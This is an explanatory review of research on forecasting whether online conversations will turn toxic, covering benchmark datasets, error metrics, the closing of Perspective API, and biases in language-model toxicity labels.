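# Predicting which hateful posts will draw toxic replies: early warning signs in online conversations

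## From detecting toxic comments to forecasting them

Forecasting toxic replies means estimating, from the first comments under an online post, whether abuse will follow. It is a recent offshoot of toxic comment detection, a larger field in which researchers train software to recognise abusive comments that people have already posted. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) set out the task of forecasting from the start of a conversation. They tried to predict, from the civil openings of discussions between Wikipedia editors, which ones would later turn into personal attacks. Their dataset is still one of the two standard benchmarks for later forecasting models.

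### Threads and reply trees

A *thread* consists of the *root post*, which starts the discussion, and all the replies under it. Because each reply answers one particular comment, a thread can be drawn as a *reply tree*, with the root post at the top and a line from each comment to the one it answers. Saveski, Roy and Roy (2021), in *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter*, built reply trees for 1.18 million Twitter conversations. The tree's shape provides information that the text alone does not. Twenty people who each answer the root post once make a wide, shallow tree, while two people who go back and forth for twenty comments make a narrow, deep one.

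In an invented example from a town's online forum, Ana writes, "Why did the council take out the parking on Mill Road? Nobody asked for a bike lane." Ben answers, "There was a consultation in March. Did you read it?" Ana replies, "You call that a consultation? Forty people filled it in." Ben then writes, "Forty people who bothered. You're lazy and you only come here to whine."

Ana's opening complaint is the root post, the four comments are the thread, and the tree is a single line three replies deep. If a neighbour, Carla, had also answered Ana's complaint, the tree would have a second branch next to Ben's. The first three comments are prickly but civil. The conversation goes wrong at the fourth, a turn researchers call *derailment*.

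### Toxicity, hate speech and personal attacks

Most researchers who would call Ben's last comment toxic are using the definition from Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and will probably drive somebody out of the conversation.

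The assumption that toxic comments drive people away is questionable. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critique built on 241 papers that use or study the service, cites an experiment in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. Some readers leave when a discussion gets ugly, but others evidently stay because of it. A comment that drove everyone away would draw no abusive replies, so forecasting those replies requires accounting for both groups.

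*Hate speech* is narrower. It attacks people, or encourages violence against them, because of a group trait such as race, religion or sex. Ben's insult isn't hate speech because it targets Ana's supposed laziness, but it would be if it targeted her nationality. People disagree about exactly what counts. The definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* includes pejorative and discriminatory language as well as outright attacks, and it covers images and gestures too, but international human rights law has no universal definition.

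A *personal attack* is a "rude, insulting, or disrespectful" comment aimed at another person in the same conversation, according to the definition Zhang and colleagues gave the crowd workers who checked their data. A post that insults a whole religion is hate speech, but it is a personal attack only if it is aimed at somebody in the thread. *Before the Outrage* (Ollagnier, 2025), a review of about fifty studies on predicting antisocial behaviour, similarly distinguishes harm to individuals from harm to groups.

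Chakraborty and Masud (2022) complain in *Nipping in the Bud* that researchers often use "hate speech" as an umbrella term for toxicity, offence, abuse and provocation. This matters because a model trained on quarrels between Wikipedia editors may be of little use on a thread where everyone agrees with a slur, since nobody there attacks another participant. When two studies disagree about whether hostility spreads, it is worth checking first whether they measured the same thing.

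### Detection and forecasting

A detector scores a comment after it has been posted. Perspective works this way, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, according to Hartmann and colleagues. It scores each text alone, without the thread around it. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service, so researchers are now looking for replacements. On the Mill Road thread, a good detector would correctly let the first three comments through and flag the fourth, but only after the insult had been posted.

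A *forecaster* takes the thread so far and returns the chance that it will turn toxic later. Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?*, write this as a conditional probability, P(event | conversation up to time t), where the event is a personal attack. The forecaster makes a new estimate after each comment, so the formula includes time. For Mill Road it might give 20% after Ana's root post, 35% after Ben's question and 60% after Ana's retort (these numbers are made up). Whoever runs the forecaster sets a *threshold*, say 50%, and the system raises an *alarm* once the estimate goes above it. Here the alarm would come after the third comment, one comment before the attack. Researchers call this lead the *horizon*.

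Forecasting is difficult because an attack may come in the next comment, in twenty comments, or never, and the thread may stop at any point. *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) describes the resulting tradeoff between early alarms, which rest on thin evidence, and late ones, which may leave no time to act. A detector doesn't have this problem because the comment it scores is already complete.

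*Forecasting the presence and intensity of hostility on Instagram* (2018) splits forecasting into two tasks. The first is to predict whether a hostile comment will arrive when every comment so far is harmless. The second is to predict, once a hostile comment has appeared, whether more than a chosen number will follow. Ana and Ben's thread is a case for the first task. A post that opens with a slur is closer to the second, and because it is hateful from the start, a forecast of how much abuse will follow is more useful than a yes or no.

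The literature is also inconsistent in its labels, and Ollagnier found the same kind of task called "detection" in some papers and "prediction" in others. The full title of the 2018 Wikipedia paper includes "detecting early signs", although its task is forecasting. A system's input is a clearer guide to what it does, since a system that needs to see the toxic comment is a detector.

### Why a moderator would want a forecast

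Most moderation is reactive. Someone posts abuse, another user reports it or a moderator finds it, and the moderator removes the comment or bans its author. Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, point out that even when this works well, readers have already seen the comment, it may have spread, and the discussion has been disrupted. Faster detection shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. Reactive work also wears down moderators, who spend their days reading abuse and sometimes face threats from the people they sanction.

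One way around this is to approve every comment before it appears, as *The New York Times* does. But even with software helping to sort the queue, the paper opened comments on its top stories for only eight hours on weekdays, Schluger and colleagues reported in 2022. Approval also prevents quick exchanges, and moderators still have to read all the abuse, even though the public doesn't see it.

The other way is to step in while a conversation is tense but still civil. A moderator who looked at Mill Road after the third comment could post the consultation figures, or remind both neighbours of the forum's rules. After the fourth comment, the choices are mostly punishments. No team has time to watch every live conversation, so a forecaster would help by flagging the few worth a look. The same researchers worry that a careless moderator could use a forecast to shut down a conversation, or blame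 the people in it, for something nobody has yet done.

### A post's tone is a poor guide to its replies

Using a detector to find the most hateful root posts and then watching their replies works less well than a moderator might expect. In *Would your tweet invoke hate on the fly*, Dahiya, Sharma and colleagues (2021) found no significant correlation between how hateful a tweet was and how hateful its reply thread became. A hateful post may draw calm replies, while a harmless one like Ana's complaint about parking, which no detector would have picked out, may draw hateful ones.

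Further down the thread, a tweet's tone does help predict the tone of its replies. In Twitter conversations around news outlets, Saveski and colleagues found that a reply to a toxic tweet was toxic with probability 0.30, compared with 0.18 for a reply to a non-toxic tweet. Even so, seven in ten replies to toxic tweets were not toxic. This does not contradict the finding about root posts, because the researchers excluded direct replies to the root and compared only exchanges between participants in conversations already under way.

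A larger corpus suggests that a moderator who followed only toxic comments would miss most toxic replies. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) analysed 1.25 million comments from news sites, each rated by several crowd workers. A majority of raters judged 7.6% of the comments toxic, and these drew toxic replies 2.39 times as often as the others did. With only one rater per comment the ratio drops to 1.63, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the labelling. If 7.6% of the comments that received replies were also toxic, then about 16 of every 100 toxic replies would answer a toxic comment and about 84 a non-toxic one, because toxic comments are so much rarer.

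### Counting the errors

Researchers test a forecaster on past conversations whose outcomes they know, scoring each conversation as a whole. Under Kim and colleagues' rules, an alarm on a conversation that ends in an attack counts as correct only if it comes before the attack. If a conversation stays civil, a single alarm at any point makes it a false positive, even if the estimated risk drops again a comment later.

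The counts in the table are a real result, scaled to 100 conversations and rounded. The result comes from Gemma2 9B, a Google language model that Tran and colleagues trained further for the task. It was the most accurate of the 13 models they compared on arguments from ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation turns toxic | 38 | 12 | 50 |
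| Conversation stays civil | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

*Recall* is the share of conversations turning toxic that set off an alarm in time, here 38 of 50, or 76%. The *false positive rate* is the share of civil conversations that set off an alarm, here 17 of 50, or 34%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that prove right, here 38 of 55, or 69%. Recall and precision trade off, because a lower threshold catches more derailments but also disturbs more people who are merely arguing. Kim and colleagues cite a user study in which 62% of participants called false positives a common issue.

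*F1* combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Here it is 72%. F1 is popular, but it is rather easy to score well on with data like these. A rule that raises an alarm for every conversation has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives it an F1 of 67% without any skill. One of the 13 models, an older one called BERT-large, scored 65.5%, below that rule, even though it correctly raised no alarm for about two thirds of the civil conversations. This can happen because F1 ignores correct forecasts that a conversation will stay civil, such as the 33 in the bottom row. Accuracy, the share of all conversations forecast correctly, does count them (71 of 100 here), and many researchers prefer it for that reason.

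The last term is the *base rate*, the share of all conversations that turn toxic. It is 50% in the table because the researchers matched each derailed conversation with a civil one. Toxicity is much rarer on real forums. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, and the figure for the news comments above was 7.6%. The share of threads that turn toxic will be higher than the share of comments, because a thread can contain many comments, but it will still usually be far below 50%.

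Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the base rate, since each uses only one row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it falls sharply when derailments are rare. If 50 of 1,000 conversations turn toxic, the same forecaster still catches 38 of them, but it also raises false alarms on 34% of the other 950, or 323 conversations, so only 38 of its 361 alarms are right. Precision drops from 69% to about 11%, and F1 from 72% to 18%. These figures are probably somewhat too pessimistic, because the civil conversations in a matched dataset are likely to resemble the derailed ones more than ordinary quiet threads do, and a forecaster may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary threads. Still, reaching 50% precision at this base rate would require the false positive rate to fall from 34% to 4% with no loss of recall.

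## Choosing the outcome and labelling past conversations

Training or testing a forecaster requires past conversations whose outcomes are already known. Researchers have to decide which event counts as the outcome and who judges whether it happened, and these choices vary a good deal between studies.

### Four outcomes a forecaster can predict

Suppose the Mill Road thread continues after Ben calls Ana lazy. Two neighbours who had not yet posted insult Ben, and four others go back to arguing about parking. Whether the thread "went bad", and when, depends on the outcome chosen.

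Both standard datasets use a personal attack as the outcome. In the Mill Road thread, the attack comes at the fourth comment, and later comments are ignored. Zhang and colleagues wanted to study people who turn on each other after a civil start, so they looked for attacks by one of the first two people to comment. An attack is a fairly clear event, and it gives moderators a definite moment to act before. But the label is the same whether one insult follows or two hundred. It also leaves out strangers who arrive only to be abusive, like Ben's two critics, and threads where everyone agrees with a slur. These cases may matter most when the original post is hateful.

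Another approach is to score everything that comes after a given point. Saveski and colleagues predicted from a conversation's early stages whether it would become more or less toxic. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2023), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, scored what followed replies to hate speech to learn which replies calm a discussion and which inflame it. Their score depends on how many civil and uncivil comments follow and how many different people write them, and it matched human judgements better than earlier measures did. Counting people is sensible because ten insults from one user are a different problem from ten insults from ten users. A moderator still cannot tell from an overall score when the toxic replies will come. Labelling a thread "more toxic than usual" also requires a definition of usual, since a thread that is calm for an election story might be very toxic for a gardening one.

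When the concern is hate speech specifically, some researchers predict *hate intensity*, a score from 0 to 1 that combines a classifier's output with a list of hateful words. *Predicting Hate Intensity of Twitter Conversation Threads* (2022) forecasts it for a window of several upcoming replies instead of for each reply. Unlike a yes-or-no label, the score shows how hateful the replies are. However, a single score for a window can hide one vicious threat among calm replies, and the word list misses coded insults that aren't on it. Ben's remark would probably score low too, because it has nothing to do with a group trait.

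The narrowest outcome is whether a particular user's next reply will be toxic, which Saveski and colleagues also tried to predict. This would suit a website that wants to show people a reminder before they post. But it requires knowing who is about to write, so it misses people who haven't joined the conversation yet. A mistaken forecast about a person is also more unfair than a mistaken forecast about a thread.

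### The Wikipedia conversations

Wikipedia editors discuss changes to articles on *talk pages*. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed roughly 50 million of these conversations from the site's edit history. Because a random sample would have contained hardly any attacks, the researchers first scored the comments with Perspective API and kept two groups of candidates. In the civil group, every comment scored below 0.4. In the other, some comment after the first two scored at least 0.6, and every earlier comment scored below 0.4.

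Three crowd workers then read each candidate conversation and decided whether its last comment was a personal attack on someone in it. In early trials, workers also counted attacks on outside groups or on Wikipedia itself, so the researchers added a question asking who was being attacked. They kept a conversation only if all three workers saw an attack, which left 435 of the 3,218 candidates. Requiring agreement removed ambiguous cases, such as an editor's remark about documenting things "however ridiculous we find them", which might be an insult or a statement of policy.

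In a second job, workers read the conversations in snippets of three comments and looked for any earlier rudeness. The researchers discarded 24 pairs in which the conversation had turned nasty before the attack, and 6 in which the supposedly civil conversation was not civil. Adding 232 attacks that they had verified themselves, each paired with a civil conversation, brought the total to 1,270 conversations.

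Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019), in *Trouble on the Horizon*, used the same procedure to enlarge the set to 4,188 conversations. The original conversations were mostly short, so the researchers added ones with at least four comments before the attack, and capped the length at ten comments to avoid overwhelming the workers.

This filtering makes the labels trustworthy but the conversations a little unnatural. Kim and colleagues point out that a set of conversations without earlier rudeness is unlikely to include arguments that got heated and then cooled down, which are the kind that cause false alarms. The first pass with Perspective is another weakness, because crowd workers never saw attacks it scored below 0.6. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that they might have missed subtle attacks and suggested adding other evidence, such as editors blocking one another.

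### The ChangeMyView conversations

On ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Moderators remove comments that break the forum's Rule 2, "Don't be rude or hostile to other users." Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil used those removals as labels because they worried that the strict Wikipedia labels might not match what moderators care about in practice. A conversation counts as derailed if it ends in a comment that was removed under Rule 2 and written by someone who had already taken part. The first version of their dataset had 6,842 conversations.

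Tran and colleagues extended the collection to 2022 and reported 19,578 conversations in July 2025. They left out any conversation containing a comment deleted for another reason, since the remaining text no longer matched what the participants had seen. Kim and colleagues reported 20,576 conversations in the extended set in May 2026. The counts differ by only about 5%, but anyone comparing results should check which release each study used.

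Moderators' decisions are realistic but noisy labels. Moderators miss some rude comments, so a few of the "civil" conversations are not civil. Nobody checked that the comments before the removed one were polite, so a forecasting model can make correct predictions on this set from hostility that is already there, which is closer to detection than to forecasting.

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil also left the root post out of the conversations, so a model trained on their data learns how an exchange between commenters goes wrong, but not which posts provoke trouble.

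### Why half the conversations are civil

Both datasets pair every derailed conversation with a civil one of similar length. In the Wikipedia data, both conversations come from the same talk page, and where Zhang and colleagues found several possible pairs, they chose the one closest in time. In the ChangeMyView data, both are under the same root post.

Researchers pair conversations mainly to control for topic. Conversations about politics and religion go wrong more often than others, so a model trained on unpaired data could score well just by spotting the word "abortion". When both halves of a pair share a topic, the model has to rely on how people talk to each other. Matching by length likewise keeps the model from using length as a cue. Researchers also keep the two halves of each pair together when they divide the data into training and test portions, because a model trained on one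 half might recognise the topic of the other.

An even split also makes accuracy easy to interpret, because random guessing gets 50%. If only 1 conversation in 100 derailed, a system that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate but would miss every derailment.

This design is good for research on conversational dynamics, but it is an odd way to test a moderation tool. Moderators know that some topics attract fights and would want the software to use that fact, but topic doesn't help predict the outcome in the paired data.

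### Turning a score into a yes or no

Researchers studying millions of comments can't pay people to read them all, so most use an automatic labeller. For years this was usually Perspective, which gives each comment a score between 0 and 1. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the score doesn't correspond to agreement among readers, to severity, or to how common such comments are, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of readers would object. To label each comment as toxic or not, researchers pick a cut-off, often 0.7, and many never report it. Zhang and colleagues took more care than most by using two cut-offs and discarding the comments that scored between them.

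The cut-off for calling a comment toxic can change a result by a factor of ten. Yue ran two free classifiers, Detoxify and IMSYPP, over the same news comments to see whether bigger comment sections are more toxic. At its usual cut-off, Detoxify flagged 3.8% of comments, and toxicity rose by 0.15 percentage points each time a comment section doubled in size. IMSYPP flagged 37.3%, and the rise was 1.58 points. When Yue adjusted both to flag 7.6% of comments, the share that crowd workers had called toxic, the rises were 0.32 and 0.34 points, compared with 0.32 using the crowd's own labels.

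Perspective has other known faults as a labeller. Hartmann and colleagues note that it reads only the first 501 characters of a comment, and that it scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 but the same insult in English at 0.97. Perspective's F1 against human labels of incivility in tweets by members of Congress did not exceed 0.33 at any cut-off.

Human labels are imperfect too. In the two Wikipedia jobs, workers agreed 67.8% of the time on whether a comment was a personal attack and 87.5% of the time on whether a snippet contained anything toxic. Raw percentages can make labels look more reliable than they are, because most comments are harmless. Two labellers who each flagged 7.6% of comments at random would agree on 86% of them. Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. On the news comments, the kappa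 between one randomly chosen rater and the majority of the others was 0.43.

Toxicity labels also depend on whether raters can see the comment being answered. In one set of about 9,900 replies from news comment sections, the original raters read each reply alone and called 7.2% toxic. Other raters, who could also read the comment being answered, called only 1.2% of the same replies toxic.

### Perspective closes

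Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026 because, according to its notice, AI has advanced and demand for "a standalone tool" of this kind has fallen. It accepted requests for access and higher quotas only until February 2026, and it offers no direct help with switching to a replacement.

Once Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to check its old scores or score new comments in the same way. Perspective scoring was the first step in building the Wikipedia set, so researchers who want to extend the set will need a different filter. Old work was already difficult to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. According to Hartmann and colleagues, when other researchers re-scored a well-known collection of text prompts with a later version, the number counted as toxic fell by 49%.

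Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so that future tools can at least be compared with it. The available substitutes all have drawbacks. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's free moderation service can change while keeping the same name, much as Perspective did. For new projects, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or models that researchers can download and keep at a fixed version.

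### Language models as labellers

Many researchers will replace Perspective with a large language model. Yue's October 2026 study tested how that affects some well-known findings about toxic conversations. It used 1.25 million news comments from about 271,000 threads. Most comments had four crowd raters, and a comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 answered the same question as the raters, with the same definitions. Six other language models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, also labelled comments, but most labelled only a 5% sample.

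The table compares the crowd's labels with those from Haiku, a single rater, and Detoxify when it flags as many comments as the crowd does. The first two rows are in percentage points. The last row is the rate at which toxic comments draw toxic replies, divided by the rate for other comments.

| | Crowd | One rater | Detoxify | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in toxicity per level of reply depth | −0.12 | −0.08 | +0.01 | +0.93 |
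| Change in toxic share per doubling of thread length | +0.15 | +0.26 | +0.22 | +1.93 |
| Toxic replies to toxic comments, relative to others | 2.39 | 1.63 | 2.70 | 1.80 |

Toxicity falls very slightly as a thread gets deeper according to the crowd's labels, but rises 4.7 points by the fifth level of replies according to Haiku's. That is a large rise for a collection where only 7.6% of comments are toxic. Someone relying on Haiku would conclude that online arguments steadily escalate, but the crowd's labels don't show that on these news sites.

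The cause is that Haiku is more likely to flag a comment as toxic if it contains words like "you". It flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among comments the crowd considered non-toxic, it flagged 12% of those without a second-person word and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. People deep in a thread are usually talking to each other, so 61% of the non-toxic comments six or more levels down contain a second-person word, compared with 23% of root comments. Haiku's mistakes are therefore more common deep in a thread. When Yue compared only comments with the same number of second-person words, Haiku's spurious rise disappeared.

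Haiku's labels also make longer threads look much more toxic than the crowd's labels do, with a slope of 1.93 against 0.15. Part of the gap is because Haiku flagged more comments as toxic (22%). When the crowd's votes are used to flag the same share, the slope rises only to 0.71.

Haiku's labels show a stronger link between toxic comments and toxic replies than the crowd's when both flag the same share of comments, with a ratio of 1.80 against 1.60. At its own, lower flag rate the crowd's ratio is 2.39, because flagging fewer comments always strengthens this ratio. Seeing the parent comment also affected human raters and Haiku differently. On the replies with two sets of human ratings, it raised the ratio from 2.48 to 3.36 for people and lowered it from 1.46 to 1.24 for Haiku. Haiku seems to rate a rude reply as milder when it can see that the parent comment is also rude.

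#### Changing only the pronouns

Comments that say "you" might also differ from others in other ways, such as disagreeing more. To test whether the word itself was responsible, Yue replaced "you" with "they", "your" with "their" and so on in all 24,116 second-person comments of the 5% sample, and had Haiku label them again. The gap between Haiku's depth slope and the crowd's shrank by two thirds, from 1.23 points per level to 0.40, and within individual threads it disappeared. For Sonnet, the overall gap shrank by 73%.

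The reverse edit, changing "they" to "you" in clearly harmless comments, raised the share that Haiku flagged from 9.8% to 14.6% among deeper replies and from 17.0% to 22.1% among root comments. No human rated the edited versions, which is a limitation because some edits may really have changed how rude a comment was. For example, "You're lecturing a fence post", which Haiku flagged, is arguably ruder than "They're lecturing a fence post", which it did not flag.

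Yue's evidence suggests that the gap between the model and the raters is not mainly due to real hostility that the raters overlooked. Among comments in which no rater found anything wrong, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those with no second-person word and 42.9% of those with four or more. Raters who could see the parent comment, and so knew who was being addressed, also didn't find toxicity rising with depth.

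Telling Haiku that addressing somebody is not in itself toxic made the spurious rise slightly larger, and so did showing it the parent comment. Letting Haiku reason at length before answering made the rise much larger.

The harm from this bias varies by model and dataset. All seven language models over-flagged comments containing "you", but when they flagged only as many comments as the crowd did, the five open models distorted the depth trend less than the two Claude models, and Gemma, one of the open models, barely distorted it. Haiku also over-flagged these comments in Reddit and Wikipedia discussions, though less so when it answered each dataset's own question. In those discussions, the bias mostly weakened real trends rather than creating false ones. All the data are in English. Detoxify, which Yue used as a stand-in for Perspective, shows almost no change with depth, so the older findings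 made with Perspective probably don't have this error.

Direct address, such as "you", is one of the signs that a conversation may derail. If a language model supplies the labels, "you" will look like a stronger warning sign than it is, because part of its apparent link to toxicity will come from the labelling.

#### Why good agreement doesn't help

Researchers usually check a labeller against a few hundred human labels and report the kappa. That kappa pools comments from all depths, but labelling errors can distort a trend if they are more common at some depths than others. Yue gives an example in which 10% of comments are toxic at every depth. A labeller catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of harmless root comments, a rate that rises by one percentage point with each level down. Its kappa is a respectable 0.58, but its labels show toxicity rising by 0.9 percentage points per level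 when the true rate is constant.

Yue also proves more generally that even a labeller with a kappa of 0.9, flagging as many news comments as the crowd, could produce any depth slope from −1.30 to +1.65. Higher agreement helps on average, and none of the labellers with a kappa of 0.6 or more reversed a trend. But the language models all scored between 0.10 and 0.33, lower than a single human rater. Among the seven that flagged comments at the crowd's rate, the two that agreed best with the crowd distorted the depth trend most.

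A standard statistical correction makes the error larger. It divides the measured slope by the share of toxic comments the labeller flags minus the share of harmless ones it flags. For Haiku that difference is about 0.46, so the false slope of +0.93 becomes +2.02. The correction is meant for errors that fall evenly across a thread, which only shrink a trend. It magnifies errors that vary with the thread's structure.

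#### A small sample, chosen deliberately

Yue's remedy, Threadsafe, is to collect human labels for the comments that most affect the result. The language model first scores every comment. Humans then label a small pilot sample, and a statistical model trained on that sample predicts how raters would label each remaining comment. Humans label more comments in four further waves, and a comment is more likely to be picked if it has a lot of influence on the trend and its label is hard to predict. For the depth trend, the influential comments are those far above or below the average depth. For the thread-length trend, they are those in short threads.

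The final estimate is

Σ *bᵢpᵢ* + Σ *bᵢ*(*Zᵢ* − *pᵢ*)/*πᵢ*

where *bᵢ* is a comment's influence on the trend, *pᵢ* the predicted chance that raters would call it toxic, *Zᵢ* the human label (1 for toxic, 0 for not), and *πᵢ* the probability that the comment was picked. The first sum runs over all comments and the second only over those that humans labelled. Dividing by *πᵢ* lets each labelled comment stand in for the ones that humans never saw, so a comment with a 1 in 50 chance of being picked counts 50 times. Because the researcher sets those chances, the correction cancels the prediction errors on average, however bad the language model is.

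Yue tested this in simulations on fully human-labelled data. With 1,000 labels, the typical margin of error on the depth trend was ±0.54 points, narrow enough to rule out Haiku's +0.93. With 250 labels, the margin was ±1.34, which was too wide to do so. Even 8,000 labels, with a margin of ±0.16, were too few to distinguish the crowd's slight fall from no change. Measuring how often toxic comments draw toxic replies takes more labels, because humans have to label both the comment and the reply. Detecting a labeller's error in that measure took 8,000 to 16,000 labels on the news comments, and sometimes more.

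Threadsafe corrects a trend but not the individual labels, so a training set labelled by a language model would still contain errors. Researchers who train a forecaster on such labels can still apply the same principle by checking them separately at each comment depth, at each thread length, and for comments with and without "you".

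## Warning signs in the wording

People are often curt with each other before anyone makes an insult. Zhang and colleagues used their paired Wikipedia conversations to test whether that curtness appears in the first comment and first reply, while the discussion is still civil.

Two exchanges on the Wikipedia talk page about the Dyatlov Pass incident, in which nine Soviet hikers died in 1959, illustrate the difference in wording. In the first, an editor asks, "Why there's no mention of it here?" and the reply begins, "So what you're saying is". In the second, an editor asks whether a newspaper is a reliable source, and the reply begins, "I would assume". The editors disagree in both exchanges, but only one ended in a personal attack. Most readers would guess that it was the first, because of its blunt questions.

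### Politeness strategies and types of opening comment

Zhang and colleagues took some of their signs from the politeness theory of the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson. *Positive politeness* builds rapport, for example with greetings, thanks and "please". *Negative politeness* makes a comment less imposing, usually with hedges like "I think" or "it seems". The researchers also counted direct questions and sentences that start with "you" or "your", which are both blunt.

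To find these signs, the researchers used software to map the grammar of each sentence, linking every word to the word it depends on, and then searched the maps for fixed patterns. This method distinguishes "Your sources don't matter" from "I checked your sources", which uses "your" in a less confrontational way. The software checked each comment for 19 politeness strategies.

The researchers also used the data to find signs specific to Wikipedia. They assumed that two comments serve the same purpose if people tend to answer them in the same way. They built a table *R* recording which phrasings occur in which replies, and compressed it with a standard technique called singular value decomposition, *R* ≈ *USV*ᵀ. This places phrasings that occur in similar replies close together in a small space. A second table, *P*, records which phrasings in a comment drew which replies. Computing *PVS*⁻¹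 puts those phrasings in the same space, so that phrasings with similar answers end up near each other even if they share no words. Grouping nearby phrasings produced six types of comment.

| Type | Example from Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Factual check | "The census is not talking about families here." |
| Moderation | "If you continue, you may be blocked from editing." |
| Coordination | "Let me know if you agree with this" |
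| Casual remark | "What's with this flag image?" |
| Action statement | "The page was deleted as self-promotion." |
| Opinion | "This article seems to have a lot of bias." |

The types came from a separate collection of Wikipedia conversations, so the researchers did not shape them to fit the attacks they were trying to predict.

### Signs of attack and signs of civility

Direct questions and sentences opening with "you" were more common in the first comments of conversations that later derailed, and factual checks were somewhat more common there too. Conversations that stayed civil had more greetings, thanks, hedges, and coordination and opinion comments at the start.

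First replies followed much the same pattern, but pronouns stood out more. First replies in conversations that derailed used more second-person words, while those in civil conversations more often had sentences starting with "I" or "we". The researchers suggest that people who write "you" may be pushing back, while those who write "I" or "we" may be offering to help.

Some of these findings are firmer than others. When dozens of signs are tested, a few will seem to matter by luck, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, the Bonferroni correction. Direct questions, opening with "you" and greetings all passed, but thanks in the first comment, factual checks, opinions and one of the hedging measures did not.

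The differences are also small. The researchers measured them with the *log-odds ratio*, which is zero when a sign is equally common in both groups, and counted a sign as notable at 0.2 or above. If they used natural logarithms, a sign with a ratio of 0.2 that appears in 30% of civil openings would appear in about 34% of the others.

Future victims sometimes write bluntly too, so a moderator who treats blunt wording as evidence of fault would sometimes blame the victim. In the 608 conversations that the eventual attacker started, both people tended to write bluntly, and the future victim used "you" especially often in the reply. In the 662 that the future victim started, the first comment looked much like the start of a civil conversation, and the warning signs became clear only when the attacker joined in.

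These findings are all correlations. Bluntness might provoke attacks, or people who are already annoyed might write bluntly and later lose their tempers. Zhang and colleagues note that only randomised experiments could show which explanation is right.

### How well the first two comments predict an attack

The researchers then trained logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each sign a weight and adds the weights up. The model had to pick which of two conversations from the same talk page would end in an attack, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. They always tested it on pages left out of its training.

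| Information used, from the first two comments | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Editors' experience and anonymity | 51.2% |
| Positive and negative words | 55.4% |
| All words, ignoring order | 56.7% |
| Six types of comment | 59.2% |
| Politeness strategies | 60.5% |
| Perspective toxicity scores | 60.5% |
| Politeness strategies and types of comment | 61.6% |
| The same, plus Perspective scores | 64.9% |
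| Human judgement | 72.0% |

Fifty deliberately chosen signs were better predictors than 5,000 word counts. Knowing whether an editor was a newcomer didn't help. Perspective's scores are hard to compare fairly with these results because Perspective also helped select the conversations.

The 72% human score comes from volunteers who read the same two opening comments for 100 of the pairs, with three people voting on each. The gap between that score and the model's 62% is less certain than it looks, because the margin of error on the human score is about nine points either way and the volunteers judged only pairs that the researchers had checked by hand. The model was right on 80% of the pairs that the volunteers got right, so it seems to capture part of the same intuition. Even people who could read everything in the comments got more than a quarter of the pairs wrong, so much of what decides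 whether a conversation derails evidently isn't there yet in the first two comments.

The signs are clearly more than the first moments of a fight. On the 282 pairs where the attack came after the fourth comment, the model chose correctly 67.4% of the time, while the accuracy of the word counts fell to chance. The sample is too small to conclude that later attacks are easier to predict.

Moderators need to judge conversations one at a time, which is harder than picking between two. If the model's scores for the two groups form overlapping bell curves, 61.6% accuracy on pairs corresponds to roughly 58% on single conversations. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tested the same signs on single conversations and got 58.9% on the larger Wikipedia set, which is consistent with the 2018 result. On ChangeMyView, accuracy dropped to 54.4%. The method raised an alarm for 48% of the conversations that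 derailed there and 40% of those that stayed civil, so its alarms were hardly useful. This is probably because ChangeMyView exists for arguing, so direct questions and flat contradiction are normal there.

### What comes before toxicity on GitHub

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and discuss bugs and proposed changes. In *Toxicity Ahead*, Imran, Zita and colleagues (2025) looked for the comments where these discussions start to go wrong. Most of their toxic threads had been locked by project maintainers as too heated, off-topic or spam. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out comments that might be toxic, and two of the researchers checked them.

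The same two researchers then looked through each thread for earlier comments where the discussion visibly turned from the problem at hand towards negativity. The paper calls these "derailment points", but "turning points" is clearer because they come before the toxicity. The researchers found 382 of them in 159 threads, 88 of which had more than one. They set aside 34 other threads where toxicity came without warning.

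The table gives the share of comments containing each kind of word. The ordinary comments come from the same threads, before anything toxic was posted.

| | Ordinary comments | Turning points | First toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-person words ("you", "your") | 43.9% | 60.7% | 75.5% |
| Negation ("not", "no") | 55.3% | 70.2% | 71.1% |
| Question words ("why", "how") | 43.9% | 57.1% | 59.7% |
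| Reasoning words ("because", "since") | 61.4% | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| Emphasis ("actually", "really") | 42.5% | 53.4% | 59.7% |

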